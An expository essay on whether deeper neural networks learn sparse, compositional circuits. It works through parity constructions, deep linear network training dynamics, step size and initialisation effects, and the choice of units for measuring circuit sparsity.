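# Do deeper neural networks learn sparse, compositional circuits, and how can this be measured?

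## The hypothesis and the terms needed to test it

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as an image or some text, and passes it through layers of neurons to produce an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the error on a set of examples, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A network generalises if it also does well on inputs outside its training examples. A deep network has many layers.

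Deep networks generalise much better than classical learning theory suggests they should, and there is no agreed explanation. A common hypothesis is that most of a trained network's computation follows a few paths through its layers, and that these paths combine simple steps into complex functions. On this view, that structure is why the network performs well on inputs it wasn't trained on. It would also make networks easier to understand, because once researchers found the few important paths, they could ignore the rest.

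### Paths and circuits in a small network

A small example network has two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output), and one output, y. The first hidden layer has neurons a1 and a2, and the second has b1 and b2. Both inputs connect to both a's, both a's to both b's, and both b's to y, which makes 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 connections, or edges. A path is a chain of edges from an input to the output, such as x1 → a1 → b2 → y. Each path includes one input, one a and one b, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths.

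A circuit is a part of the network that is claimed to carry out a particular behaviour. If the claim is that only a1 and b1 matter for y, the circuit has four of the ten edges (x1 → a1, x2 → a1, a1 → b1, b1 → y) and two of the eight paths. Researchers usually test such a claim by ablation, which means replacing the activity of a2 and b2 with zero, with their averages over many inputs, or with their values on another input, and then measuring how much y changes. If y barely changes, the result supports the claim but does not prove it.

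The number of paths grows much faster than the number of edges. A third hidden layer of two neurons would raise the edges from ten to fourteen and double the paths to sixteen. Ten hidden layers of a hundred neurons each, with the same two inputs and one output, would give 2 × 10²⁰ paths. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) defines the contribution of any subnetwork as the sum over its paths. Because the number of paths grows exponentially, it uses an algorithm that looks only for the top-ranked ones.

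Residual connections and attention heads make modern networks harder to draw as graphs. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so a signal can go through the layer or around it. Twelve such layers give 2¹² = 4,096 routes, even when each layer counts as a single block. An attention head is a component of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and it moves information between positions in a text. It recalculates how much each position takes from the others for every input, so an edge through the head may be strong for one sentence and close to zero for the next.

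### Four claims that can fail separately

The hypothesis runs together several claims that need different evidence.

The concentration claim is that a small share of the paths produces most of a given behaviour. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, by Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, gives the version for large language models, in which small subnetworks are mainly responsible for the models' capabilities.

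The composition claim is that each step along those paths is simple and depends on only a few earlier results, and that complexity comes from stacking the steps. For example, a language model that completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" might have stored the whole answer, or it might go from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found the two-step route inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their work is cited by Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) in *Position*, a paper that puts this kind of structure at the centre of deep learning theory.

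The depth claim is that deeper networks are more concentrated. The generalisation claim is that more concentrated networks do better on new inputs. A stronger version is that concentration causes them to do better.

A network can have some of these properties without the others. If a network ran a thousand copies of the same step-by-step procedure in parallel and averaged their outputs, its computation would be compositional but not concentrated, because no small set of paths would carry most of the result. A handful of neurons acting as a lookup table for the training examples would be concentrated, but would have almost no composition and be useless on new inputs. A small circuit can also implement a shortcut, such as recognising cows by the grass behind them, which fails on a photo of a cow on a beach.

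The depth claim can also come out true through counting alone. If exactly half the neurons in every hidden layer matter, then in a network with two hidden layers, a quarter of all paths run only through neurons that matter. With ten hidden layers, the share is about one in a thousand, although no layer is any sparser. A test therefore needs a null model, a network or calculation without learned structure that shows how much concentration would occur anyway.

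"Deeper" is also ambiguous. It can refer to total depth, the number of layers in a network, or to layer position, where a layer sits between input and output. Suppose the share of inactive neurons rises from 50% in the first layer to 90% in the last, in both a four-layer and a sixteen-layer network. Sparsity then increases with layer position, but total depth makes no difference to the average. If the share were instead 50% in every layer of the four-layer network and 90% in every layer of the sixteen-layer one, sparsity would depend only on total depth. The depth claim is about total depth, so measuring a single network can't test it.

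### Functions built from small pieces

The best-developed theory behind the hypothesis is more about the functions that networks have to learn than about the networks themselves. Danhofer and colleagues call a function of *d* variables compositionally sparse if it is a composition of simpler functions that each depend on at most *c* variables, where *c* is a small constant. The number of these simpler functions must grow no faster than a polynomial in *d* (such as *d*² or *d*³, but not 2^*d*). One can draw such a function as a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a diagram of arrows without loops. The inputs are the starting nodes, each later node is one of the simpler functions, and no node has more than *c* incoming arrows.

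Parity is a good example. The parity of eight bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. For two bits this is the operation XOR, which gives 1 exactly when the bits differ. We can compute the parity of eight bits by taking the XOR of neighbouring pairs (four XORs), then of the results in pairs (two more), then of the last two results (one more). For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 the first level gives 1, 0, 0, 1, the second gives 1, 1, and the third gives 0, which is correct because the input has four ones. This method uses seven functions of two variables each, on three levels. For *d* bits it uses *d* − 1 such functions.

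The number of extra gates a shallow parity circuit needs depends on what each gate can compute. Suppose the circuit uses AND gates that take any number of bits or negated bits, followed by a single OR gate. Flipping one bit always flips the parity, so an AND gate that left out a bit would fire on two inputs with opposite parity and give the wrong output for one of them. Every AND gate must therefore take all eight bits, so it fires on exactly one input pattern. Half of the 256 patterns have odd parity, so the circuit needs 128 AND gates and amounts to a lookup table. For a hundred bits, it would need 2⁹⁹ AND gates.

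The explosion disappears with threshold units, which fire when a weighted sum reaches a set value and are much closer to the neurons in real networks. For eight bits, the network can have eight hidden units, where unit *k* fires if at least *k* of the bits are 1, and an output unit that adds them up with alternating signs. If the input has three ones, the first three units fire and the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If it has four, the sum is 0. Nine units are therefore enough for eight bits, and 101 are enough for a hundred bits. The tree can also be built from threshold units, with three for each XOR: one for OR, one for AND, and one that fires when the OR is on and the AND is off.

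| Solution for eight-bit parity | Gates | Edges | Input-to-output paths | Most inputs to one gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of ANDs, then an OR | 129 | 1,152 | 1,024 | 128 |
| One hidden layer of threshold units | 9 | 72 | 64 | 8 |
| Tree of XORs, three threshold units each | 21 | 42 | 64 | 2 |

Of the two threshold solutions, the shallow one has fewer gates, the tree has fewer edges, and both have the same number of paths. So even when both designs are fully known, which one is sparser depends on what we count. The shallow design also shows that a densely wired layer can compute a compositionally sparse function. Compositional sparsity is a property of the function, and we can't read it directly from the weights.

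*Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) illustrates the value of depth with a tree that multiplies eight numbers in pairs, and claims that a flat network would need exponentially many neurons to compute the same product. But if each number is +1 or −1, the product gives the parity of the number of −1s, which a flat network can compute with nine threshold units. The claim may well hold for arbitrary real numbers, but it would need to specify the type of neuron and the accuracy, and the example specifies neither.

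In some cases, depth exponentially reduces the size of the network needed. Poggio cites Telgarsky's construction, in which ReLU networks produce a number of oscillations that grows exponentially with their depth, and shallower networks need exponential width to match it. Danhofer and colleagues restate a more general result from earlier work by Poggio's group. To approximate compositionally sparse functions of *d* variables to within an error ε, a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of ε^(−*d*) parameters, while a deep network that copies the function's DAG needs on the order of *d*ε^(−2). With eight inputs and an error of 0.1, ignoring constants, the shallow network needs 100 million parameters and the deep one needs 800. However, the shallow figure is a worst case over a whole class of functions, and a particular function, such as parity on bits, can need far fewer parameters.

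### What the existence theorem leaves open

Danhofer and colleagues prove that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse. A function is efficiently computable if a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, can compute it in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the input. Nearly all functions of practical interest meet this condition.

The proof uses Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates. At each step, a Turing machine only reads one cell of its tape, consults its internal state, writes a symbol and moves. Its whole run can therefore be written as a circuit with gates for each step, and a run of *T* steps needs on the order of *T* log *T* gates. Some of these gates may have many inputs, but a gate with *k* inputs can be replaced by a tree of *k* − 1 two-input gates. An AND of twelve bits, for example, becomes eleven two-input ANDs on four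 levels. The circuit stays polynomial in size and every gate now has two inputs, so the circuit, drawn as a DAG, satisfies the definition. For functions of real numbers, Poggio first fixes a precision, so that inputs and outputs become strings of bits. He then replaces each gate with a small cluster of neurons, which yields a deep network of polynomial size that achieves the chosen precision.

This result concerns what deep networks can represent, but it is weak support for the hypothesis about trained networks because it covers so much. A network's own calculation, at fixed precision, is efficiently computable as long as the network's size is polynomial in the number of inputs. A network with random weights, or one that has memorised its training set, therefore also computes a compositionally sparse function, so we learn nothing about training by finding that a trained network does. The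 condition is also about growth as *d* increases. For a single network with a fixed input size, "polynomially many" sets no limit, since any finite number of pieces is below some polynomial.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the sparse structure. Danhofer and colleagues acknowledge this, citing a 1986 result by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, on which modern cryptography depends), then no efficient learner can learn certain polynomial-size circuits from their inputs and outputs alone. This is plausible because encryption functions are quick to compute, and therefore compositionally sparse, but are designed so that nobody can work them out from examples.

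Compositional functions are easier to learn when the intermediate steps are visible. Danhofer and colleagues note that a learner can acquire any efficiently computable function if it gets separate training data for each of the small constituent functions. They also note that SGD can efficiently learn "staircase" functions, whose simpler terms lead up to the harder ones, when it trains a specialised network layer by layer. They consider it an open question whether ordinary SGD finds the constituent functions of an ordinary task by itself.

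Even a network that learned a sparse decomposition of parity could have learned any one of many. XOR gives the same answer in any order and any grouping, so 135,135 trees of seven XORs compute the parity of eight bits, 315 of them with three levels. Parity can also be computed without a tree, because it depends only on the sum of the bits, which is what the nine-unit network uses. This makes parity an example of what statisticians call a multi-index model, in which the output depends on a few weighted sums of the inputs. Danhofer and colleagues discuss such models as a rival explanation of how networks cope with high-dimensional data. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), who borrow tools from statistical physics in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, similarly do not expect a single canonical account of how a network organises information from fine to coarse.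 Failing to find one particular tree therefore does not show that a network lacks compositional structure.

### Programs, general circuits and shallow circuits

If theory allows so many solutions, what does training pick? There are several positions on this, and they disagree about more than emphasis.

On one view, deep learning is a search for programs, in which gradient descent adjusts continuous weights but ends up with something like a short program made of reusable parts. The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction from the 1960s, in which an ideal learner favours the shortest program that reproduces the data. No computer can run that learner, and deep learning would be a workable substitute. Poggio applies the idea to circuits. He argues that because the target function has a sparse DAG, optimisation can proceed as a hierarchical search over sparse structures, and he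 describes the space of these structures as polynomial in size, while the full space is exponential. This seems too strong, because a polynomial number of gates can still be wired together in exponentially many ways, and the cryptographic result rules out any search that always succeeds quickly. Danhofer and colleagues are more cautious and treat finding the right DAG as the main difficulty.

Most networks look like a mess inside. People who hold the program view reply that a games console would also look like a mess to someone probing single transistors, although it certainly runs a program. That is a fair point, but it means that any failure to find a sparse circuit might be due to looking at the wrong level. Such failures can count against the view only if its supporters say in advance which level is the right one.

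In *Hypothesis*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Pope (2022) proposes that gradient descent favours general circuits. In his toy case, a network could memorise two training examples with two attention heads, one for each example, or with a single head that handles both. Training reinforces the single head whenever either example comes up. It reinforces each separate head on only one example, and updates from all the other data weaken that head in between. Over time the shared head should become dominant. Pope used this to explain grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples for arithmetic problems and then, after much more training, starts to solve unseen ones too.

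Pope calls a circuit "general" if it gives correct predictions on many training examples, and he says that both solutions in his toy case would probably fail on new data. His argument therefore supports concentration but does not establish a link to generalisation. He had not tested the argument, but he suggested two predictions to check. As training goes on, a small group of neurons should become important for many different outputs, and deleting the most important neurons should do more and more damage. In *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*, Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues have since proposed a related mechanism for language models, in which examples that push the weights in the same direction lead to solutions that generalise.

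In the comments on Pope's post, Rohin Shah suggested a different explanation of grokking. He thought these small arithmetic tasks may have only two available solutions, memorisation and the true rule, and that the switch between them looks slow only because a network that already fits its data receives very small updates. If so, a higher learning rate should speed up the switch. Tom Lieberum tested this and found that a tenfold increase shortened the switch from roughly 1,700 steps to 150 for modular addition. No increase helped on a harder task with permutations, and Shah backed away from the prediction. He had thought all along that Pope's account, in which shallow circuits gradually merge, was probably right for most networks and that grokking was an exception.

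The opposing hypothesis is that this merging mostly doesn't happen. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* argues that once training has found a strategy that works reasonably well, improving it bit by bit is easier than replacing it, even with a simpler one. Training should then tend to produce combinations of shallow circuits. For language models, this suggests something like an enormous lookup table whose entries are short circuits, packed into shared neurons, with a quick and equally shallow process that selects which ones to use. One objection is that if short circuits can feed into one another, a big enough collection can compute anything, so the hypothesis no longer differs from the program view. The two therefore have to be distinguished by how long the chains get within a single pass through the network, since a language model that writes out its reasoning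 can link many short circuits through the text, whatever happens inside each pass.

A sparse circuit for a single input would fit all of these positions, but they predict different measurements across many inputs. In a network full of general circuits, the same few paths should matter for many inputs. In a large collection of shallow circuits, each input should need only a few paths, but the paths should differ between inputs, so a count over the whole dataset would show most of the network in use.

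## How training divides a task among pathways as depth grows

In theory, many different networks can perform the same task, so any concentration of the task in a few parts of a trained network has to come from training. Researchers can't calculate in advance what training will produce in a large network, but they can for a few simplified networks made of separate pathways that all feed the same output. In these networks, they can work out how much of the output each pathway will supply. That share depends on depth, but also on the step size and the starting weights.

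### The cost of a pathway under weight decay

Networks are often trained with weight decay, which adds a small multiple of the sum of all squared weights to the error being minimised.

The simplest pathway is a chain of *L* weights that multiply a signal one after another, so its strength *b* is their product. Different weights can give the same strength but have different sums of squares. For example, the pairs (1, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2) both give a strength of 1/4, but their sums of squares are 1.06 and 0.5. For a given strength, the sum is smallest when the weights are equal in magnitude. This is because the average of the *L* squares is at least their geometric mean, |*b*|^(2/*L*), so the sum is at least *L*|*b*|^(2/*L*), with equality only when the squares are equal.

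Suppose four separate chains must have strengths that add up to 1. The network can use a single chain, (1, 0, 0, 0), or split the signal evenly, (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). With two weights per chain, the penalty is 2 either way. With four weights per chain, the penalty is 4 for the single chain and 4 × 4 × (1/4)^(1/2) = 8 for the even split. In general, with *L* weights per chain, the penalty for an even split over *H* chains is *H*^(1−2/*L*) times the penalty for a single chain. As *L* grows, this factor approaches *H*, so the penalty becomes nearly proportional to the number of active chains.

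This calculation gives the solution with the smallest penalty, but training may not reach it. Weight decay can also remove a useful pathway that starts too weak. Suppose the penalty shrinks each weight *s* at a rate of 0.01*s*, and the target strength is 1. In a four-weight chain, the error raises *s* at a rate of at most *s*³, which is less than 0.01*s* whenever *s* is below 0.1. If the weights start below 0.1, they therefore shrink to zero. A two-weight chain avoids this because the error initially raises *s* at a rate close to *s*, which is greater than 0.01*s*.

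### Two pathways of equal depth

Depth can favour a single pathway even without weight decay. The evidence comes from deep linear networks, which have layers of weights but no ReLU or other nonlinearity. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli note in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) that such a network can always be rewritten as a shallow one, so depth adds nothing to what it can represent. But its learning is still nonlinear and changes with depth. These networks therefore isolate the effect of depth on training from its effect on expressive power.

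Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022), in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*, trained several deep linear networks in parallel, giving them the same input and adding their outputs. The training data linked eight items to fifteen properties. All eight items share one property, and each half of the items, each pair and each single item has one of its own. Singular value decomposition splits this task into independent "modes", each with a strength called its singular value. The strongest mode represents what all the items have in common, the next separates the two halves, and weaker ones separate pairs and single items. The pathways' contributions to each mode must add up to its singular value.

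The competition between pathways for one mode follows from their growth rates. If all *L* layers of a pathway have the same strength *s* for that mode, the pathway contributes *s*^*L* to the total. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, *s* grows at a rate of *s*^(*L*−1) times the shortfall, which is the target minus the total so far. All pathways have the same shortfall, so their growth rates differ only in the factor *s*^(*L*−1).

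At depth *L* = 2, both pathways grow by the same percentage, so the ratio between their strengths stays the same. At *L* = 3 or more, the stronger pathway grows by a larger percentage, so its strength relative to the other increases until no error remains.

Two pathways start with per-layer strengths *s* of 0.11 and 0.10, and their combined output has a target of 1. For *L* = 3, dividing one growth equation by the other and integrating shows that the difference between the pathways' values of 1/*s* stays at 1/0.10 − 1/0.11 = 0.909. Training stops when the cubes of the strengths add up to 1, so the final strengths are about 0.953 and 0.511. The pathway that started stronger ends with 0.953³, or 87%, of the signal. The same method gives it 55% at *L* = 2 and 99.7% at *L* = 4.

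The exponent *L* − 1 applies to the strength of each layer. For the end-to-end strength *b* = *s*^*L*, the growth rate is *L* × *b*^(2−2/*L*) times the shortfall, and this exponent never exceeds 2. At one point, *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2026) applies *L* − 1 to end-to-end strengths, which gives an exponent of 19 instead of 1.9 at *L* = 20. Its appendix has the correct law.

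The distinction affects any comparison of depths. A 10% lead in every layer compounds to a 21% end-to-end lead at *L* = 2 and a 46% lead at *L* = 4, so the deeper pair in the example started with a larger relative lead. In the last column below, every pair starts at end-to-end strengths of 0.0121 and 0.0100, so the initial lead is the same at every depth.

| Weights per pathway (*L*) | Exponent, per layer | Exponent, end to end | Leader's final share, per-layer starts of 0.11 and 0.10 | Leader's final share, end-to-end starts of 0.0121 and 0.0100 |
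|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 3 | 2 | 1.33 | 87% | 66% |
| 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 99.7% | 76% |
| 20 | 19 | 1.9 | almost 100% | 93% |

Depth still concentrates the signal when the starts match, but much less abruptly.

In simulations with 1,000 neurons per hidden layer, Shi and colleagues found the same trend. With two weight layers, the two pathways shared each mode roughly evenly. The sharing was uneven with three and four layers, and with seven layers each of the strongest modes was mainly in one pathway. Which pathway took which mode depended on the random starting weights. Networks with ReLU or tanh (a smooth, S-shaped nonlinearity) followed the same general trend, although Shi and colleagues report no error bars for any of these runs. In theory, infinitely wide pathways would share every mode evenly, because random differences between their starting weights would average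 out.

This concentration occurs at the level of whole branches. A mode confined to one seven-layer branch can still use every neuron in that branch. With 8 inputs, 15 outputs and six hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, the branch contains 1.2 × 10²⁰ paths. Different modes can also concentrate in different branches, so the network as a whole may use every branch.

### Pathways that serve many tasks

Real tasks overlap, and a pathway that is useful for several of them gets more training. In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) analysed this with gated deep linear networks, in which switches turn neurons or edges on and off for each input. The rest of the network is linear, but the switches let it compute nonlinear functions. With four switched pathways, it can solve XOR, and its calculated learning curve closely follows that of an ordinary ReLU network trained from small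 weights.

The main example has *M* groups of input neurons and *M* groups of output neurons. The network must learn the same mapping from every input group to every output group, which makes *M*² routes. It could use a separate hidden pathway for each route or one shared pathway for all of them. Both fit the training data perfectly, but the shared pathway learns faster because every route contributes to its updates. With ten input and ten output groups, the equations give the hidden weights of a fully shared pathway a learning rate 100 times that of a dedicated one, and the input and output weights a rate 10 times as high. If a network contains both kinds of pathway, the shared one removes most of the error before the dedicated ones have learned much.

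This is close to Pope's argument for general circuits, but adds exact equations and a link to generalisation. When training covered about 40% of the routes, the network could also handle the rest, because each input group already led into the common pathway and each output group already led out of it. Saxe and colleagues found the same threshold with small images (MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs), which they rotated and permuted in different ways to create up to 10,000 tasks.

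The advantage here comes from reuse rather than depth, and the researchers chose the switches themselves. Saxe and colleagues call a representation "shared" when one pathway serves many tasks. Kim and Lee use the word in nearly the opposite sense when they write that training favours shared representations, by which they mean one signal spread over many pathways.

### When one pathway is deeper than the other

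The competing pathways so far had the same depth. When one is deeper, the shallower one usually ends up with most of the signal, which fits poorly with the idea that training prefers deep circuits.

The reason is again the factor *s*^(*L*−1). When *s* is well below 1, each extra layer multiplies the growth rate by another small number. Suppose a three-layer and a seven-layer pathway both start with an end-to-end strength of 0.01. The three-layer pathway at first grows about 2.5 times as fast, and by the time their combined strength reaches 1, it carries about 95% of the signal.

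Kim and Lee credit this result to Saxe and colleagues, but that paper's main text compares pathways by how many tasks they serve, not by their depth. The result follows from the equations only for small starting weights. Extra layers speed up growth if *s* is above 1, and can do so even when weights start at 1. In the rescaled equations of Shi and colleagues, where the last layer of each pathway starts near 0 and all earlier layers start near 1, the deeper pathway grows faster.

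When training starts from small weights, a function that either a short or a long pathway could compute tends to end up in the short one. Real networks often contain both, because residual connections let a signal skip layers. Training could still favor the long pathway if the task needed several nonlinear steps that the short one couldn't perform. This can't be tested in linear networks, because even their shortest pathway can represent any linear function.

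### Large steps spread the signal again

All the results on growth so far assume infinitely small training steps. Kim and Lee showed that large steps can reverse the outcome.

The argument starts from the sharpness of a solution, which is the steepest curvature of the error around it. If the curvature in some direction is λ, a gradient step of size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ. With a curvature of 20, a step size of 0.09 gives a factor of −0.8, so training jumps past the minimum but lands closer to it each time. A step size of 0.11 gives −1.2, and each jump lands further away. Gradient descent can therefore settle only where the sharpness is below 2/η.

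For parallel linear pathways of equal depth, the sharpness of a solution with zero error is *L* times the sum of *b*^(2−2/*L*) over the pathways. Each pathway has *L* layers, and a small change to the weight in any one of them changes the output by *b*^(1−1/*L*) times as much. The sharpness is the sum of the squares of these factors. Splitting the task evenly over *H* pathways multiplies the sharpness by *H*^(2/*L*−1) compared with a single pathway, and multiplies the weight-decay penalty by the reciprocal, *H*^(1−2/*L*).

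| Weights per pathway (*L*) | Squared weights, one pathway | Squared weights, four equal pathways | Sharpness, one pathway | Sharpness, four equal pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.76 | 3 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 20 | 20 | 69.6 | 20 | 5.74 |

Greater depth therefore increases both the advantage of using one pathway (smaller weights) and the advantage of using several (a flatter minimum). Kim and Lee's error function has no weight-decay term, so their results do not show which effect is stronger when both are present.

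In their model, training with large steps has two phases. At first all strengths are small, the sharpness is low, and one pathway outgrows the others, as under gradient flow. As it approaches the target, the sharpness rises past 2/η and the output starts to swing above and below the target. These swings move signal from the stronger pathway to the weaker ones. Each update multiplies a pathway's strength *s* by 1 − *c*, where *c* is the step size times the current error times *s*^(*L*−2), so *c* changes sign with the error. A swing up and back multiplies *s* by (1 − *c*)(1 + *c*) = 1 − *c*², so each pair of steps shrinks *s* by a small fraction, *c*². This fraction grows with the square of *s*^(*L*−2), while the later growth that restores the total is proportional only to *s*^(*L*−2), so the strong pathway loses more than it regains and the weak ones gain.

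The main experiment used two linear pathways with 20 layers each and a target of 1. Putting the whole signal in one pathway gives a sharpness of 20, and splitting it evenly gives 20 × 2^(−0.9) = 10.7. Step sizes below 2/20 = 0.1 should therefore leave the signal in one pathway, and a step size of 2/10.7 = 0.187 should split it evenly. In between, the shift toward an even split stops when the sharpness falls to 2/η, where η is the step size, so a step size of 0.14 should leave a split of about 81% to 19%. As predicted, Kim and Lee found that small steps gave a single-pathway solution, larger steps gave more balanced ones, and the sharpness settled at 2/η.

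In the same test, a small nonlinear network with two pathways, three layers and tanh activations also went from one dominant pathway at a small step size to nearly equal pathways at a large one. Nonlinear networks typically needed slightly larger steps than linear ones to balance fully. This result is encouraging, but the network is much smaller and simpler than a modern model.

The step size also has an upper limit. If it is too large, the first big swing can push the dominant pathway's strength through zero, and the analysis no longer applies. Kim and Lee calculated the largest step size that prevents this even in the worst case. It is a number divided by the single-pathway sharpness, and that number rises from 3.66 at *L* = 3 to 5.84 at *L* = 20 and about 8 at *L* = 100. Two 20-layer pathways need only 3.73 to balance fully, which is within the limit. Four such pathways would need 6.96,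 so the guarantee does not cover a fully even split among them.

Kim and Lee conclude that when pathways differ in depth, large steps override the shallow one's advantage. Their formula supports only the weaker claim that large steps reduce it. With pathways of three and seven layers and a target of 1, the flattest solution still puts about 81% of the signal in the shallow pathway, compared with 95% in the gradient-flow example. They also write that putting all the signal in a shallow pathway gives a sharper solution than putting it all in a deep one. For this pair, that is true only when the target is below about 0.11. At a target of 1, the formula gives a sharpness of 3 for the shallow pathway and 7 for the deep one.

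The proof that the swings reduce imbalance applies only near the balanced solution and assumes that the sharpness stays close to 2/η. It remains unproven that training always reaches this region from a single dominant pathway, and the evidence for this comes from the experiments.

With a target of 1, a single pathway through *L* layers becomes unstable at a step size of 2/*L*, which is 0.5 for four layers and 0.1 for twenty. At a step size of 0.15, the four-layer network would keep its signal in one pathway, while the twenty-layer network would start to spread it. A researcher comparing the two could conclude that depth reduces concentration, even though the networks differed mainly in how close they were to instability.

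### The influence of the starting weights

The starting weights matter as much as the step size. In the four-layer example, starting weights of 0.11 and 0.10 gave the stronger pathway 99.7% of the signal. With weights five times larger, 0.55 and 0.50, it gets only 72%, because the combined signal reaches the target before the gap between the pathways has had time to widen as far.

With much larger starting weights, a wide network hardly changes its internal activity during training. It fits the data by slightly adjusting the random features it started with. Researchers call this lazy learning. In Saxe and colleagues' routing task, networks fitted the training routes at every scale of starting weights, but only those with small starting weights formed a shared pathway and handled routes they had not trained on.

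The balance between layers also affects how training divides a task. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, studied a linear network with two hidden neurons and treated each neuron as a pathway. A neuron learns faster if its output weight starts much larger than its input weights. When only one neuron had a large enough imbalance, it learned the whole task before the other had begun. The network has only two layers of weights, and balanced pathways keep their initial ratio at that depth, so strong concentration does not require more depth.

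The same paper challenges an earlier finding by Goldt and colleagues (2019) that networks with sigmoidal (S-shaped) activation functions specialise and ReLU networks do not. Jarvis and colleagues chose starting weights from which a ReLU network specialised during training and a sigmoidal one did not.

Events early in training can also determine how pathways divide a task. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) temporarily stopped one of two pathways from learning, as a simple model of covering one of a young animal's eyes. They calculated the effect for depths from 2 to 13. A block during the first 15 of 1,000 training rounds shifted the signal towards the other pathway, and the shift was larger at greater depth. A block of the same length from round 100 had almost no effect. They then trained a four-layer network with 100 neurons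 per layer. An early block put every mode in the unblocked pathway. After a late block, both pathways shared every mode equally, so four layers alone did not concentrate the modes in one pathway in this network.

### Low rank is different from few paths

Deeper linear networks also tend to learn low-rank functions, which have few active modes. Kleinman and colleagues summarise the evidence from matrix completion, the task of filling in missing entries in a table, such as film ratings. Gradient descent from small weights tends to find a low-rank table that fits the known entries, and Arora and colleagues (2019) found that this tendency is stronger in deeper networks. This tendency can help generalisation when the true table has low rank, as tables of real data often do.

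A low-rank function can still use every connection. A four-by-four table with 1/4 in every entry has rank one, although all four inputs affect all four outputs. A table with 1/2 along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has full rank, but each input affects only one output. In a single layer, the squared weights sum to 1 for both tables. In a fully connected linear network with four weight layers, the smallest possible sum is 4 for the first table and 11.3 for the second, so depth here favours the table with more connections.

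Low rank is also a poor guide to the number of paths inside the network. Suppose a network has one input, one output and three hidden layers of 100 neurons, and it only has to pass a signal through unchanged. It can use one neuron per hidden layer, with four weights of 1, whose squares add up to 4. It can also use every neuron, with weights of 1/10 into the first hidden layer and out of the last, and 1/100 between hidden layers. The signal then spreads evenly over a million paths, but the squared weights still add up to 4. The same holds if every hidden neuron is a ReLU and the signal is positive.

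In the earlier example, weight decay penalized spreading the task across the four chains because they had no weights in common. In a fully connected network, paths share most of their edges, and a million paths can incur as small a penalty as one. So a finding that weight decay or depth reduces rank is not evidence that it reduces the number of important paths.

### What limits the transfer to real models

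The most obvious limitation of this analysis is that the split into independent modes depends on linearity. In a nonlinear network, a path's contribution changes with the input. The small ReLU and tanh experiments suggest that pathways still compete under some nonlinearity, but the experiments used simple data and branches chosen in advance. Analysing linear networks also can't show that training favours compositionally sparse functions, because any composition of linear functions is itself linear.

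The predefined branches are a more serious limitation for a claim about circuits, because an ordinary layer has no separate branches. In the small network of the previous section, training that strengthens the edge a1 → b1 strengthens the paths from x1 and x2 together, so the two can't compete as separate pathways would. Some real networks do have parallel parts. Shi and colleagues point to AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier whose designers split it across two processors, and in which one half learned mostly colour and the other mostly texture. This example shows specialisation but doesn't compare networks of different depths. Attention heads are also parallel, but Kim and Lee list them among the cases their theory does not yet cover.

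The third assumption is that weights start tiny and that the layers within each pathway start balanced. Practical networks may start with larger weights, and their training usually uses random batches and adaptive step sizes, which these derivations omit. Before attributing a difference in concentration to depth, a researcher would need to vary the starting scale and learning rate at each depth and check that the difference remains.

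## Choosing what to count and how to score sparsity

The pathways in the last section were separate by design, so it was obvious what to count. An ordinary trained network has no such ready-made parts, and different ways of measuring how concentrated its computation is can give opposite answers. A researcher first has to choose which units to count, how to score each one, what to compare its activity with, whether to look at one input or many, and which formula to use to combine the scores into a single number.

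### Which units to count

In the small network with hidden neurons a1, a2, b1 and b2, the circuit through a1 and b1 contains 50% of the hidden neurons, 40% of the edges and 25% of the paths, so its share of the network depends on which of these we count.

Weights are the easiest units to count because they stay the same for every input, but for that reason they can't show whether a network uses different parts for different inputs. Their size is also a poor guide to importance. Multiplying all the weights into a ReLU neuron by 10 and dividing all the weights out of it by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged but changes any sparsity index based on weight sizes.

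Attention heads are much larger than neurons, and this difference affects the result. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared two unit sizes in five language models with two to four billion parameters. The coarse units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks (the part of a transformer layer that passes each text position through a layer of neurons), and the fine units were the single neurons inside those blocks. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the top-scoring 10% of units as that example's circuit, then looked for units that appeared in at least half of the circuits. These recurring units made up a median of 88.6% of each coarse circuit, but only 3.9% of each neuron circuit.

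The coarse circuits were stable partly because they were much the same for every task. Deleting a task's own coarse circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than deleting another task's coarse circuit. For neuron circuits, the difference was 29.4 points. Researchers who count heads and blocks will therefore find a few parts that the model uses for almost everything, while those who count neurons will find task-specific parts that vary a lot between examples.

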